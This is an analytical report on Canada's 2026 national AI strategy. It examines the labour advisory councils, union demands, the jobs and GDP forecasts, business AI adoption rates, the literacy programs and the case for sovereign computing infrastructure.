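The best public evidence that the council exists comes from CUPE, one of its members, which reported on October 7 that it had presented its position at the council's first meeting. The file name of the accompanying photo, which CUPE credits to Solomon's X account, dates the meeting to September. CUPE lists the participants as Solomon, Secretary of State for Labour John Zerucelli, Senator Hassan Yussuff, who is a former president of the Canadian Labour Congress, and representatives of 12 unions.

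The government has apparently not published the names of the 12 unions, any terms of reference or any minutes, and there is no public record of a second meeting by early December. It did name the members of a similar council on AI and culture on November 19, in Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026). Without published terms of reference, outsiders can't tell whether the labour council may choose its own subjects, how often it will meet or whether ministers have to respond to its advice.

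### The council that includes employers

The government already had another body where it could have discussed AI at work. Jobs Minister Patty Hajdu and Zerucelli launched the Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy on March 12, 2026, and it met the same day, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Government of Canada creates new Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy* (2026). The council includes government, employers and unions. The table draws on CUPE's account of the AI council and on the Government of Canada's *Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy* (2026).

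| | AI and Labour Advisory Council | Tripartite Advisory Council |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting | Probably September 2026 | March 12, 2026 |
| Unions | 12, with no published list | Canadian Labour Congress, Unifor, Fédération des travailleurs et travailleuses du Québec (FTQ) |
| Employers | None reported | Business Council of Canada, Conseil du patronat du Québec, and the association of federally regulated transport and communications employers |
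| Government | Solomon and Zerucelli | The deputy minister of labour, as interim chair |
| Subject | AI's effects on workers and the policies to govern it | Federal labour policy, including labour standards, safety and industrial relations |
| Form of advice | Not published | Confidential, by consensus where possible, with dissents allowed |

Unions can speak more freely about a particular company when its lobbyists are absent, and 12 unions can agree on a position without first bargaining with business. But Solomon can also reject their advice much more easily than he could reject, for example, a rule on notice that both Unifor and the Business Council of Canada had accepted.

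The Tripartite Council is also more directly connected to labour law, because it advises Hajdu and Zerucelli, who are responsible for the Canada Labour Code, the main federal law on working conditions and collective bargaining. AI is not on its list of subjects, but its mandate covers "emerging issues in the world of work". Zerucelli is a link between the two councils, since he attended the first meeting of the AI and Labour Advisory Council and receives the Tripartite Council's advice.

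Unions have had little representation on the government's broader AI bodies. They held one of the 28 seats on the AI Strategy Task Force, and none of the 13 members of the National Council on Artificial Intelligence listed in *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) is a union leader.

### What the unions want

Canadian unions mostly accept that employers will use AI. *L'intelligence collective face à l'intelligence artificielle* (Veillette, 2026) reports that Olivier Carrière, general secretary of the FTQ, said AI can make work easier or help people do it better. He added that employers also use it to speed up work, watch employees more closely, reduce their autonomy and eliminate jobs. The FTQ had just held two days of discussion with more than a hundred activists. It wants workers and their unions to be informed, consulted and able to negotiate the terms on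 which AI enters a workplace.

CUPE made a similar request at the council, asking that employers notify and consult unions before introducing AI, and negotiate with them if the system will affect jobs or working conditions. A company has less room to compromise once it has signed a five-year software contract and reorganized a department around it.

CUPE also wants to strengthen Bill C-36, the privacy bill, with three prohibitions:

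- continuous surveillance, and any monitoring of workers on breaks, after hours or in places such as washrooms
- high-risk technology such as facial or emotion recognition in the workplace
- automated decision systems for significant employment decisions such as discipline and dismissal

The third would go well beyond the bill as introduced. Suppose software at a bank flags an employee as unproductive and the bank dismisses her. C-36 would help her get an explanation, while CUPE's rule would forbid the bank from using the software for that decision at all. Parliament would have to draft such a ban carefully, because C-36 defines these systems so broadly that the definition could cover a simple attendance spreadsheet that a manager consults before issuing a warning. A narrower version could require a person with real authority to make the decision and give reasons other than the software's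 score.

On April 30, an alliance of unions representing 32,000 telecommunications workers told the House of Commons industry committee that companies were using AI to monitor staff and to disguise the accents of workers in overseas call centres, according to Narcity's *Telecom union wants restrictions over use of AI*. The unions' members include employees of Bell, Rogers and Telus. Federal labour law covers telecommunications, so Parliament could act on these complaints directly.

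PIPSC, a union of scientists and other professionals in the federal public service, wants a permanent joint committee to oversee the government's use of AI. It also asks for an independent regulator and for collective agreements that provide advance notice, retraining and protection from AI surveillance. The government could agree to much of this without a new law because it is the employer.

CUPE and other labour groups also wanted Ottawa to make employers retrain workers displaced by AI and to bar publicly funded companies from cutting jobs. The strategy includes neither request, nor the one for notice to unions, according to HRD's *Federal government releases national AI strategy putting workforce transformation at the centre*. The government promises only to "assess" training for mid-career workers, with the aim of expanding employer-led programs. The 2024 federal budget was more specific,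 with $50 million to retrain workers displaced by AI, according to The Logic.

### How the unions reacted

Labour leaders responded differently to the finished strategy. On launch day, Bea Bruske, president of the Canadian Labour Congress, called for stronger AI laws, independent oversight and a greater role for unions. The Congress's *Statement from CLC President, Bea Bruske, on the Federal Government’s AI strategy* (2026) also welcomed the government's "proactive approach". Bruske sits on the Tripartite Council, and her organization had met with Solomon in April, so she had reason to keep good relations with the government.

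Five days later, NUPGE's *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) was much harsher. NUPGE, a federation of unions whose members work mainly in provincial public services, agreed with the strategy that workers should shape how AI is used, but found no details of the laws needed to protect them. Its president, Bert Blundon, compared the plan to playing hockey short-handed, with no chance to leave your own end. NUPGE also wants public control of key AI infrastructure, which goes further than most of the other unions' requests.

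In October, the Canadian Labour Congress campaigned against Bill C-39, which it regards as an attack on the right to strike, and announced a "war room" to oppose it. The dispute also affects AI, because the threat of a strike is usually a union's strongest means of persuading an employer to limit monitoring software. If C-39 weakens that threat, consultation with Solomon would do little to make up for the loss.

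### Advice and enforceable rights

The new council advises the minister, who may follow, change or ignore its advice. It does not give workers or unions an enforceable right, which would let them take an employer who breaks a rule to a court, tribunal or inspector and obtain an order. For example, if the council recommended 90 days' notice before any AI system is installed, a railway would have no duty to give notice until Parliament passed a law or the railway agreed to a contract that required it.

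The Canada Labour Code contains a limited right of this kind. An employer with a collective agreement must generally give the union at least 120 days' notice of a technological change that is likely to affect the working conditions or job security of a significant number of employees. The union can then ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board for permission to reopen bargaining. But the Code defines technological change in terms of new "equipment or material", so it is debatable whether an update to software the company already uses would count. The rule also doesn't cover workers without a union. Updating it to mention AI would be a smaller step than writing a new law, and would give the unions much of what they want on notice.

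However, few workers would benefit. The private-sector part of the Code covered about 22,000 employers and 1,060,000 employees in late 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Building Canada Strong for All*. These employees work in industries such as banking, telecommunications, airlines, railways, ports and trucking between provinces. Provincial law governs most other workplaces, including supermarkets, factories, hospitals, schools and law firms. Federal public servants bargain under a separate federal statute.

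The unions' requests therefore differ greatly in how many people they could help.

| Request | Who could benefit | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the Canada Labour Code | About 1.06 million employees | Parliament |
| Workplace limits in Bill C-36 | Employees of federally regulated businesses | Parliament |
| A joint committee on AI in government | Federal public servants | The federal government as employer |
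| No job cuts at publicly funded companies | Employees of any company that takes the money | Federal ministers, through funding contracts |
| Better Employment Insurance | Most employees in Canada | Parliament |
| The same rights for everyone else | Provincially regulated workers | Each province |

Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs, is the broadest of these because it covers employees whether or not the federal government regulates their industry. The government also plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars helping businesses adopt AI, and it could require firms that accept the money, including provincially regulated ones, to consult their staff. A duty to consult and retrain staff would be easier to justify than a complete ban on job cuts, since a company may need to shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

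The strategy calls the government's approach "pro-worker", which it defines as designing technology to augment people's expertise rather than displace them. It also promises productivity gains that flow "into paychecks, not just profits". None of its key actions requires employers to do either. In the launch release from the Prime Minister's Office (2026), Hajdu likewise spoke of giving workers tools to strengthen their skills but did not mention rights.

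### The promise of 250,000 jobs

The government's main argument that workers will gain from AI is a forecast of new jobs, but ISED's AI for All gives two incompatible versions of it. The list of outcomes gives a maximum of "up to 250,000" new jobs by 2031 from wider use of AI, while the chapter on skills treats the same number as a minimum, projecting "over 250,000 new AI-relevant jobs" by that year.

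ISED gives no method, source or starting point for either version. It also does not say whether it has subtracted the jobs that AI will eliminate, though the word "created" suggests that it has not. If an insurer lays off 40 claims clerks and hires ten people to run its new claims software, the result is a gross gain of ten jobs but a net loss of 30.

The definition is just as unclear. ISED counts 150,000 existing jobs "directly associated with AI". If the target means 250,000 more of the same kind, the total would have to more than double in five years, to 400,000. If "AI-relevant" includes any job in which someone regularly uses AI, the target would be easy to reach and a poor measure of employment. An accounting firm, for example, could make an ordinary vacancy count by adding chatbot use to the list of required skills.

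The Prime Minister's Office connects the jobs to $200 billion of extra economic growth, but this doesn't explain how the jobs figure was calculated. ISED expects the growth to come from labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. A more productive company can cut its prices, sell more and hire, or it can make the same amount with fewer people. The outcome depends mostly on whether customers want more of its product. ISED also equates the $200 billion with a 3 percent increase in gross domestic product (GDP). Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion a year, and 3 percent of that is about $100 billion, so the $200 billion may be a total over several years.

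Even if the figure is accurate, 250,000 jobs would be modest. That averages 50,000 a year over five years, in a country with about 21 million workers.

### The 90,000 placements

The government's other figure is easier to trace. It promises "up to 90,000 AI-related job opportunities", and ISED divides them by program:

- **45,000** through the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs, which subsidize the wages of students and young workers
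- **35,000** through other initiatives such as Skills for Success, a program that mainly funds training in basic workplace skills
- **10,000** through ADOPT and AI+X, two programs of Mitacs, a non-profit that places student researchers with companies

Most of these are not permanent jobs, since summer jobs last a few months at most and training courses aren't jobs. The two programs in the first group are older than the strategy and together already support tens of thousands of positions a year. The government could therefore reach much of its target by steering existing placements toward AI, without adding any. That might still help students who would otherwise have spent the summer doing clerical work. ISED doesn't specify how many of the 90,000 would be additional, or what would make a placement "AI-related".

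It is also unclear whether the 90,000 are part of the 250,000. Readers should not add the two figures together.

The placements address a problem that ISED acknowledges. A chart in the strategy lists "entry-level roles shrinking" among the barriers workers face, with job placements and retraining as the solution. The government thus expects AI to remove some junior positions, although it doesn't estimate how many. A placement can give a graduate the experience she would otherwise have gained in a junior job, but employers may still have no position for her afterwards.

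### What research shows about Canadian jobs

So far, Canadian research has found little job loss from AI. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, cites business data showing that 6 percent of firms that had implemented AI cut employment because of it in 2024. By mid-2025, 12 percent of adopting firms expected job losses. The first figure covers actual cuts and the second covers expectations, so they do not prove that losses doubled.

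Fewer than 15 percent of businesses used AI in 2025, so those expecting job losses made up less than 2 percent of all businesses. If adoption rose to the government's target of 60 percent and the same share of adopters expected job losses, the figure would be about 7 percent. Later adopters may behave differently, so the 7 percent figure is a rough guide to scale rather than a forecast.

Data of this kind also count firms rather than workers, so a bank that eliminates 2,000 positions counts the same as a bakery that eliminates one. Large companies matter most here, and they are further ahead in adopting AI. The think tank cites a KPMG survey of Canada's biggest corporations in which 93 percent had begun to invest in and implement AI, though only 31 percent of those had fully embedded generative AI in their operations.

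The Statistics Canada figures that a senator put to Solomon in April count workers instead. They show no overall job losses, but slow job growth among young people. Companies may be using AI for tasks they once gave to junior staff, but young people's job growth also usually slows in a weak economy, when employers stop hiring before they lay people off. A better test would compare young people in jobs that AI can largely do, such as basic programming or customer support, with those in jobs it can't, such as roofing. If only the first group fell behind after these tools spread, AI would be the more likely cause.

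Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canada unveils a national AI strategy promising 250,000 jobs* reported a research body's warning that AI could first eliminate more than twice as many jobs as the government promises, or over 500,000. Subtracting one figure from the other may not give the net change in jobs, because the counts of "AI-relevant" jobs and lost jobs may cover different occupations and years.

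ISED cites more encouraging evidence, including a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries, Canada among them. In that survey, 80 percent said AI had improved their performance. But it was conducted in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and covered only people who still had jobs, so it left out anyone AI had replaced. ISED's other example is Maya HTT, a Quebec company whose industrial AI projects it credits with more than 1,000 jobs "created and maintained". That combined figure doesn't show how many of the jobs were new.

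The available research supports neither a gain of 250,000 jobs nor a loss of half a million. It gives the most reason to worry about young people looking for their first job. The placements, although mostly temporary, are a more relevant response for them than the national total.

### How Statistics Canada will measure the effects

In the strategy, ISED assigns Statistics Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Measurement Program to track AI's effects on society, the labour market and the economy in order to "guide policy and maximize benefits". The program has $25 million over six years, according to AllMind AI's *Unions press Ottawa to force companies to consult employees before adopting AI*, an automated summary of a news story. ISED does not list the program's questions or give a date for its first results.

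According to the same summary, unions want better tracking of layoffs related to AI and changes to the Canada Labour Code that would make employers disclose how they use AI. CUPE's *Submission to the Social Affairs, Science and Technology Committee* (2026), a brief for a Senate study of AI, has a section on the data needed to understand workplace risks.

A record of AI-related layoffs would be useful but hard to interpret. Most layoffs have several causes, and the employer decides which one to report. A company that wants to impress investors may credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while one that fears bad publicity may blame falling sales. The record would also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff, such as when a law firm that used to hire ten graduates a year now hires six.

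Statistics Canada could avoid some of these problems by linking its business surveys, which already show which firms use AI, to tax and payroll records, which show how many people each firm employs and what it pays them. The agency could then follow firms that adopt AI for several years and compare them with similar firms that do not. That would reveal slower hiring as well as layoffs, and would show whether productivity gains were raising workers' pay. The comparison would still need care, because companies that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, which would make the technology look better for jobs than it is.

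Such a study would also let the government test its own forecast, but ISED would first have to define an AI-relevant job and publish how many existed when the strategy began.

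## Raising business use of AI from 12 to 60 percent

The government's jobs forecast assumes that many more businesses will use AI. In AI for All, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promises to raise the share from "12% today" to 60 percent by 2034. The 12 percent figure was a year out of date. Statistics Canada's *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, second quarter 2026* (2026) put the share at 19.2 percent on May 27, 2026, the day Carney said the strategy would come out the following week. The target is therefore closer than the government suggested, although about half of businesses still have no plans to use AI.

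### What the adoption rate measures

The adoption rate is the share of businesses that report using AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months. Statistics Canada surveyed a random sample of employers each spring from 2024 to 2026. In 2026, 9,251 of the 21,105 employers it contacted responded, according to its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). The rate was 6.1 percent in 2024, 12.2 percent in 2025 and 19.2 percent in 2026.

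Statistics Canada's *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, third quarter of 2026* (2026) asks about plans to use AI "in producing goods or delivering services", which leaves out some uses. Its examples are machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. A plumber who has a chatbot write a job advertisement could reasonably answer no, because the advertisement is not part of the service, while an accountant who has one summarize a client's records should answer yes. The rate also doesn't measure how much a business uses AI, so a business running one small trial counts the same as one that has redesigned its factory.

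Elsewhere in the strategy, ISED states the target more loosely, saying that 60 percent of businesses "will have adopted AI tools". The plumber would count under that wording. In a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office, Carney promised "nearly two thirds", which would be several percentage points higher.

### How fast adoption would have to grow

Raising business use of AI from 12 percent in 2025 to 60 percent in 2034 requires a gain of 48 points in nine years, or a little over 5 points a year. That is compound growth of about 20 percent a year. The 2026 figure was 19.2 percent, which leaves 41 points to gain in eight years. That is still about 5 points a year, but compound growth of only 15 percent.

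Adoption has recently grown faster than that. It rose by 6 percentage points in the year to spring 2025 and by 7 points in the following year. At 7 points a year, it would pass 60 percent in early 2032, two years ahead of schedule.

Businesses have also underestimated their own use of AI. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) found that 14.5 percent planned to use AI over the following year and 66.7 percent had no plans to. By summer 2026, the share with no plans had fallen to 52.7 percent, according to Friesen's *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (2026).

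The later gains will probably be harder. In spring 2026, 40.0 percent of businesses told Statistics Canada that AI was not relevant to them. To reach 60 percent, the government would need nearly all the remaining businesses to adopt AI, or would have to persuade some of the 40 percent that it is relevant. Even in information and culture, the leading industry, only 42.3 percent of businesses used AI. The share was 40.4 percent in finance and insurance, 9.2 percent in construction and 4.5 percent in agriculture.

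Agriculture is one of the strategy's five priority sectors, and most of the others are also starting from a low level. In summer 2025, only 7.2 percent of manufacturers planned to use AI, down from 13.1 percent a year earlier. The share was 6.6 percent in transportation and 3.4 percent in mining, oil and gas. Health care was the exception, at 23.2 percent.

The adoption rate tripled before the strategy existed. If it reaches 60 percent, that alone won't show that the government's programs caused the increase.

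### The end of the survey

Statistics Canada has also ended the survey that measured the government's progress. The summer 2026 round was the last because of federal budget cuts, according to Future of Good's *StatCan releases final survey on Canadian businesses*. That round asked about future plans, so 19.2 percent is the last figure for actual use. The agency's AI measurement program, also called TechStat, will start publishing business statistics in 2027.

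A new survey question could raise the reported rate even if no business changed how it used AI. In November 2025, the United States Census Bureau stopped asking whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any business function". The reported share jumped, and the writer Dror Poleg warns against treating the whole jump as growth in adoption. If TechStat makes a similar change, the agency should ask both questions for at least a year so that others can separate the effect of the new wording from real growth.

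### Comparisons with other countries

ISED writes that about 8 percent of Canadian small and medium-sized enterprises have adopted AI, compared with 18 percent in France, 26 percent in Germany and 29 to 42 percent in the leading Nordic countries. ISED doesn't name a source for these figures.

The 8 percent can't come from the same measure as the 12 percent. ISED notes that micro, small and medium-sized firms make up 99 percent of Canadian businesses. If only 8 percent of them used AI, the national rate would be below 9 percent even if every large company used it. Small firms trail large ones by much less in the 2026 survey than ISED's figure implies. In that survey, 19.9 percent of businesses with one to four employees used AI, compared with 27.8 percent of those with 100 or more.

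International comparisons also depend on survey design. Eurostat's regular survey of European businesses leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, while the Canadian survey includes them. The American survey covers the past two weeks, and the Canadian one covers the past year. Canada may well trail Germany, but these figures can't show by how much.

Even within Canada, the results vary widely depending on the question asked. The table draws on the strategy, the 2026 business survey, a survey for the Privacy Commissioner that the Western Standard reported on, and Global News' *1 in 3 Canadian workers have used generative AI tools, StatCan says*.

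| Group | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employers, spring 2026 | AI used to produce goods or deliver services in the past year | 19.2% |
| Businesses, 2025 | AI used for "business operations" | 16% |
| SMEs, undated | AI "adopted", with no definition | About 8% |
| Workers, March 2026 | Generative AI used in their main job in the past year | Just over one in three |
| Individuals, undated | Any use, with no definition | 37% |

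### Why businesses stay away

In the strategy, ISED reports that 78 percent of non-adopting firms "don't see how AI benefits" their goods or services. It calls this a "translation problem" that practical examples could solve. The figure comes from the summer 2025 survey, in which 78.1 percent of businesses with no plans to use AI said it was not relevant to what they sold. They made up about 52 percent of all businesses.

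ISED's paraphrase changes the meaning. It suggests that owners may be missing ways AI would help, when those who call it irrelevant may be right. The survey offered "lack of knowledge" as a separate reason, and only 11.3 percent of the businesses with no plans chose it. Of the same group, 8.1 percent cited privacy or security concerns and 4.7 percent cited expense.

Still, owners who know little about AI may not realize how it could help them. A roofer might call it irrelevant without having heard of software that estimates a job from aerial photographs. Some owners probably make this mistake, since three in five Canadian workers are in occupations with high potential exposure to AI, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2025). Exposure means that AI could affect some of a job's tasks, but a business wouldn't necessarily gain by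 buying it.

### The trust and literacy rankings

ISED also blames low AI literacy and trust, citing Canada's ranks of 44th and 42nd among 47 countries in the KPMG and University of Melbourne study. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people online in late 2024 and early 2025, about a thousand in each country. Samples of that size give a reasonable national estimate, but countries with similar scores could easily swap ranks if the survey were repeated.

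The literacy results are self-reported. About 24 percent of Canadians reported any AI training, and fewer than half believed they could use AI tools effectively. The researchers did not test anyone's knowledge, so a cautious population will rank below a confident one with the same skills. People in emerging economies generally reported more trust and training than people in rich countries, which also pushed Canada down the list.

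The rankings are good evidence that Canadians feel unprepared, but weaker evidence for ISED's claim that low literacy and trust are "the binding constraints" on AI use. By ISED's own figures, Canada ranks 15th in the world for individual use, far above its rank on trust. Business use tripled in two years while the public remained wary.

Trust seems to matter more to businesses that have a use for AI. In spring 2026, 30.0 percent of firms with 100 or more employees named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier, compared with 11.6 percent of the smallest firms. The share was also high in information and culture, the industry that uses AI most. Clearer privacy rules might persuade a hospital or an insurer to expand an AI project, but they would do little to persuade a roofer who sees no use for AI.

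### Loans and regional funding

The two largest adoption programs are worth $500 million each. The first, LIFT, will help SMEs finance AI tools for their operations. It comes from the Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), a federally owned bank that lends to entrepreneurs. The strategy does not give loan sizes, interest rates or repayment terms.

Having to repay a loan gives a business a reason to avoid projects that won't pay off. A bakery that borrows $50,000 for software to predict demand needs to save more than that in unsold bread and wasted labour. But having to repay the loan may also discourage an owner who isn't sure the software will work.

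Only about one in ten businesses named cost as a barrier in spring 2026, though the share was 15.1 percent among those with 20 to 99 employees. These medium-sized firms are the most likely to benefit from LIFT, since they may need a system connected to their own machinery or records, while a five-person firm can usually pay for a chatbot subscription without a loan.

The other $500 million will expand the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which the federal regional development agencies run. The initiative funds both adoption and commercialization, so some of the money will go to companies that sell AI, but ISED does not say how much. The agencies could increase adoption most in rural areas, where 9.9 percent of businesses used AI in spring 2026, compared with 21.0 percent in urban areas. Both rates had tripled since 2024, but the gap had grown from 3 points to 11.

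Both programs are small relative to the target. Canada has more than a million businesses with employees, so going from 19 to 60 percent means over 400,000 more businesses using AI. Split among them, the two programs' funding would come to less than $2,500 per business. Most of the increase will have to come from businesses that buy AI without federal help or get it in updates to software they already own.

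Some of the businesses that get help would have adopted AI anyway. The government could estimate how many by comparing applicants that narrowly qualified with those that narrowly missed out. If both groups were using AI at similar rates two years later, the money had little effect on adoption.

ISED also plans an online tool to help owners assess their readiness for AI and identify practical uses. The tool addresses the "translation problem" better than a loan does, because owners have to see a use for AI before they borrow to buy it. ISED gives no budget for the tool. The government also intends to rely on existing tax breaks for research and investment. Its subsidized computing power is mainly for companies that build AI products.

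### The health mission and health data

Carney said that under the $200 million health mission, the health sector would drive projects that could shorten emergency room waits, expand access to primary care or reduce doctors' paperwork. ISED writes that missions work by setting "clear, measurable targets", but it sets none for this one. A usable target would name a result and a date, such as cutting the typical emergency wait by an hour in 50 hospitals by 2029.

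The strategy's best example is CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that monitors patients' blood pressure, heart rate and other data. It warns staff hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate, in time to start treatment or move the patient to intensive care. ISED cites a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* that found 26 percent fewer unexpected deaths after the hospital introduced the system. This evidence is more persuasive than a company's claim about its own product, because the researchers measured deaths rather than the accuracy of the warnings. But the study compared one hospital before and after, so other improvements in care could explain some of the drop, and another hospital might not have enough nurses to act on the warnings.

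Another example is Jenkins, an AI scribe that hundreds of emergency doctors in Alberta use to write up their notes. ISED says it lets doctors see "up to 20 percent more patients per shift" but does not give the average.

Two data projects, at $100 million each, are meant to make such tools easier to build. The Health Sector Data Space, a partnership with the Canadian Institute for Health Information, will link standardized datasets for clinical trials and research. The other will extend VITAL, a platform that connects hospital records, to five more provinces.

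Developers need both because a model learns from large numbers of past cases. Suppose a company wants to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If each hospital records test results differently and has its own approval process, the company may train its system on one city's patients and find that it works poorly elsewhere. A shared platform lets the company train and test the system on a wider range of patients.

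Provinces run most of the health system, so Ottawa needs their cooperation. It also needs patients' trust, since it expects companies as well as researchers to use the records. ISED promises strong privacy protections but does not say in the strategy whether patients could refuse to have their records used. In the business survey, 26.4 percent of health and social assistance organizations named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier to AI, and 17.6 percent named regulation.

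Even a very successful health mission would barely change the adoption rate, because Canada has far fewer hospitals than small businesses. Shorter waits and fewer deaths would be better measures of the mission's success.

### The National AI Literacy Initiative

Evan Solomon launched the literacy initiative in Edmonton on September 9, 2026, with Amii as the partner. It has separate courses for students, teachers and the general public (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative*, 2026). The budget is $13 million (Friesen, *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*, 2026).

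| | Promise in June 2026 | Launch in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-secondary students | Reach 1 million | Reach "up to" 1 million |
| School teachers | Train more than 3,000, with AI learning kits | Reach more than 50,000 |
| General public | Entry-level training accessible to all | A first version through community partners later in 2026, with open access to follow |

The target for teachers is about 17 times higher than in June, but the type of training has also changed. In June, ISED promised to train teachers with kits for their classrooms. In September, it described an online course that any teacher could open, with one chapter available on September 21 and five more due in the fall. A teacher who reads one chapter may count as "reached" without being ready to teach the subject, so the higher target isn't necessarily a bigger commitment.

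The student course lasts three hours, and students can take it only if their college or university joins. If the initiative reaches all the students and teachers it aims for, $13 million comes to about $12 each, not counting the general public. That could pay for an online course, which costs little more to offer to a million people than to a thousand, but not for much individual teaching.

The sum is small for what ISED calls a binding constraint. LIFT and the regional program together have 77 times as much funding. The government is also spending $30 million on CanCode, which teaches coding and AI to schoolchildren, and $50 million on modernizing its Job Bank website, which offers short AI courses among other services.

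The courses are also a slow way to raise business adoption, since most students won't be choosing software for a company for years. Among businesses that already use AI, only 24.0 percent of those with one to four employees had trained their staff, compared with 68.1 percent of those with 100 or more. Only 37 percent of Canadians feel adequately trained on AI (Kervin, 2026).

### AI agents for students

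The government also promises all post-secondary students access to "trusted AI agents". Carney said this would include future electricians and carpenters as well as computer scientists. The strategy doesn't define "trusted" or name a supplier, budget or start date.

The promise could be expensive because Canada has more than two million post-secondary students. Even at $5 a month per student, licences would cost over $120 million a year, about nine times the literacy initiative's budget. A cheaper option would be to negotiate a group discount and let institutions pay.

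Colleges and universities would also have to decide what students may do with the agents, since an agent that can find sources for an essay can usually write the essay too. The promise makes the most sense for students who can't afford a good tool, because others can already buy one.

### The $200 billion claim

ISED equates a 3 percent increase in GDP with "nearly $200 billion". In an economy of roughly $3 trillion, 3 percent is about $90 billion a year, or about half that. The government's figure could be a total over several years, but neither ISED nor Carney gives a period. If the gain built up evenly to 3 percent, it would total about $180 billion over three years, $270 billion over five, or $400 billion over the eight years to 2034. None of the strategy's main dates gives a total that matches the government's figure.

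Alternatively, the government may have combined two estimates. Elsewhere in the strategy, ISED cites a forecast that generative AI alone could add $187 billion a year to the economy by 2030. That sum fits the description "nearly $200 billion" but is about 6 percent of GDP. Without a published method, this explanation is only a guess.

It is also unclear how much of the gain would come from the strategy. ISED expects wider use of AI to raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". That adds up to 2 to 9 percent over eight years, so the economy could gain 3 percent from AI without any of the new programs. Carney nonetheless called the $200 billion "additional".

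He also used another figure loosely in his speech, saying that AI had contributed $140 billion to the economy over the past decade. In the strategy, that is the contribution of the whole digital sector, most of whose workers are not in AI jobs. The $200 billion is best read as an aspiration until the government publishes its calculation.

### Does adoption raise productivity?

The evidence that AI raises productivity is strongest for particular tasks. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied about 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15 percent more problems an hour. Less experienced agents gained the most. The strategy's main industrial example is Maya HTT, whose AI projects raised production line output by an average of 17 percent. ISED chose that company to illustrate success, so its results may not be typical.

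Gains on a task do not always spread to the whole business. If a law firm drafts contracts twice as fast but a partner still takes a week to review them, clients wait almost as long as before. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers in occupations where chatbots had spread quickly and found that the chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the effect may be larger now.

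Canadian evidence is mostly self-reported. Kervin notes that most people say AI makes them more productive, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and those who found AI useless may have stopped using it.

How much people use AI also matters. *StatCan’s first AI workforce survey* (Friesen, 2026) reports that a quarter of generative AI users applied it to almost none of their tasks. Among people who did not use it, 56 percent said it did not apply to their jobs.

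As a rough calculation, if a third of workers use AI and all workers start out equally productive, the users would have to produce about 9 percent more to meet the target of raising GDP by 3 percent. If a quarter of those users hardly use it, the rest would have to produce about 12 percent more. Getting existing users to do more with AI could therefore add as much to GDP as recruiting new ones, but the government's adoption target covers only the number of businesses that use it.

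## Canadian-controlled computing power

Most Canadian businesses that adopt AI will rent the computing power for it, usually from an American company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 85 percent of Canada's market for public cloud services, which are servers and storage rented over the internet, according to a Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project report cited by Global News. In the fourth pillar of AI for All, the government promises an alternative, sovereign compute, meaning chips, servers and data centres under Canadian control and law. By December 2026, the government was subsidizing computing costs for 89 companies, but the public supercomputer and large data centres it had promised apparently still had no confirmed sites.

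### Location, ownership and law

People call a data centre sovereign because it is in Canada, because Canadians own and run it, or because no foreign government can demand its data. A data centre can meet one of these tests and fail another.

If a Canadian hospital stores its patient records with an American cloud company on servers in Montréal, Canadian privacy law applies to the records. But a court in the United States can order the company to hand them over, because the company controls the servers.

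That power comes from the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018 after a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. American prosecutors demanded the emails for a drug case, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not apply to servers abroad. Congress settled the matter by requiring providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it, so the same rule applies whether the hospital's records are in Montréal or Virginia.

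To get the contents of stored patient records under the Act, American investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the records contain evidence of a crime. The provider can object, for instance because the order conflicts with Canadian law, but the judge may overrule it. A court can also forbid the provider to tell the hospital. Because of the warrant requirement, the risk to an average patient is small. It is greater for someone under investigation in the United States whose treatment records could show where she was on a certain day.

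The hospital could encrypt the records and keep the only key, so that the company could not hand over anything readable. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because software usually has to decrypt a record before analysing it.

Switching to a Canadian provider would also help, but not always completely. US jurisdiction depends on a company's ties to the United States, so a Canadian provider with American offices or customers might still receive a US order.

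| The hospital's provider | Servers in Canada | Canadian owner and operator | Exposed to a US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company, servers in Virginia | No | No | Yes |
| American company, servers in Montréal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canadian company with a US business, servers in Montréal | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Canadian company with no US ties, servers in Montréal | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |

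Losing service is a separate danger, and probably a worse one for a hospital. A day-long outage of the records system would affect every patient, while a warrant might concern only one. The strategy says that Canada's infrastructure must not depend on platforms that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. Carney warned at the launch that AI could be "weaponised against us". Later that month, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

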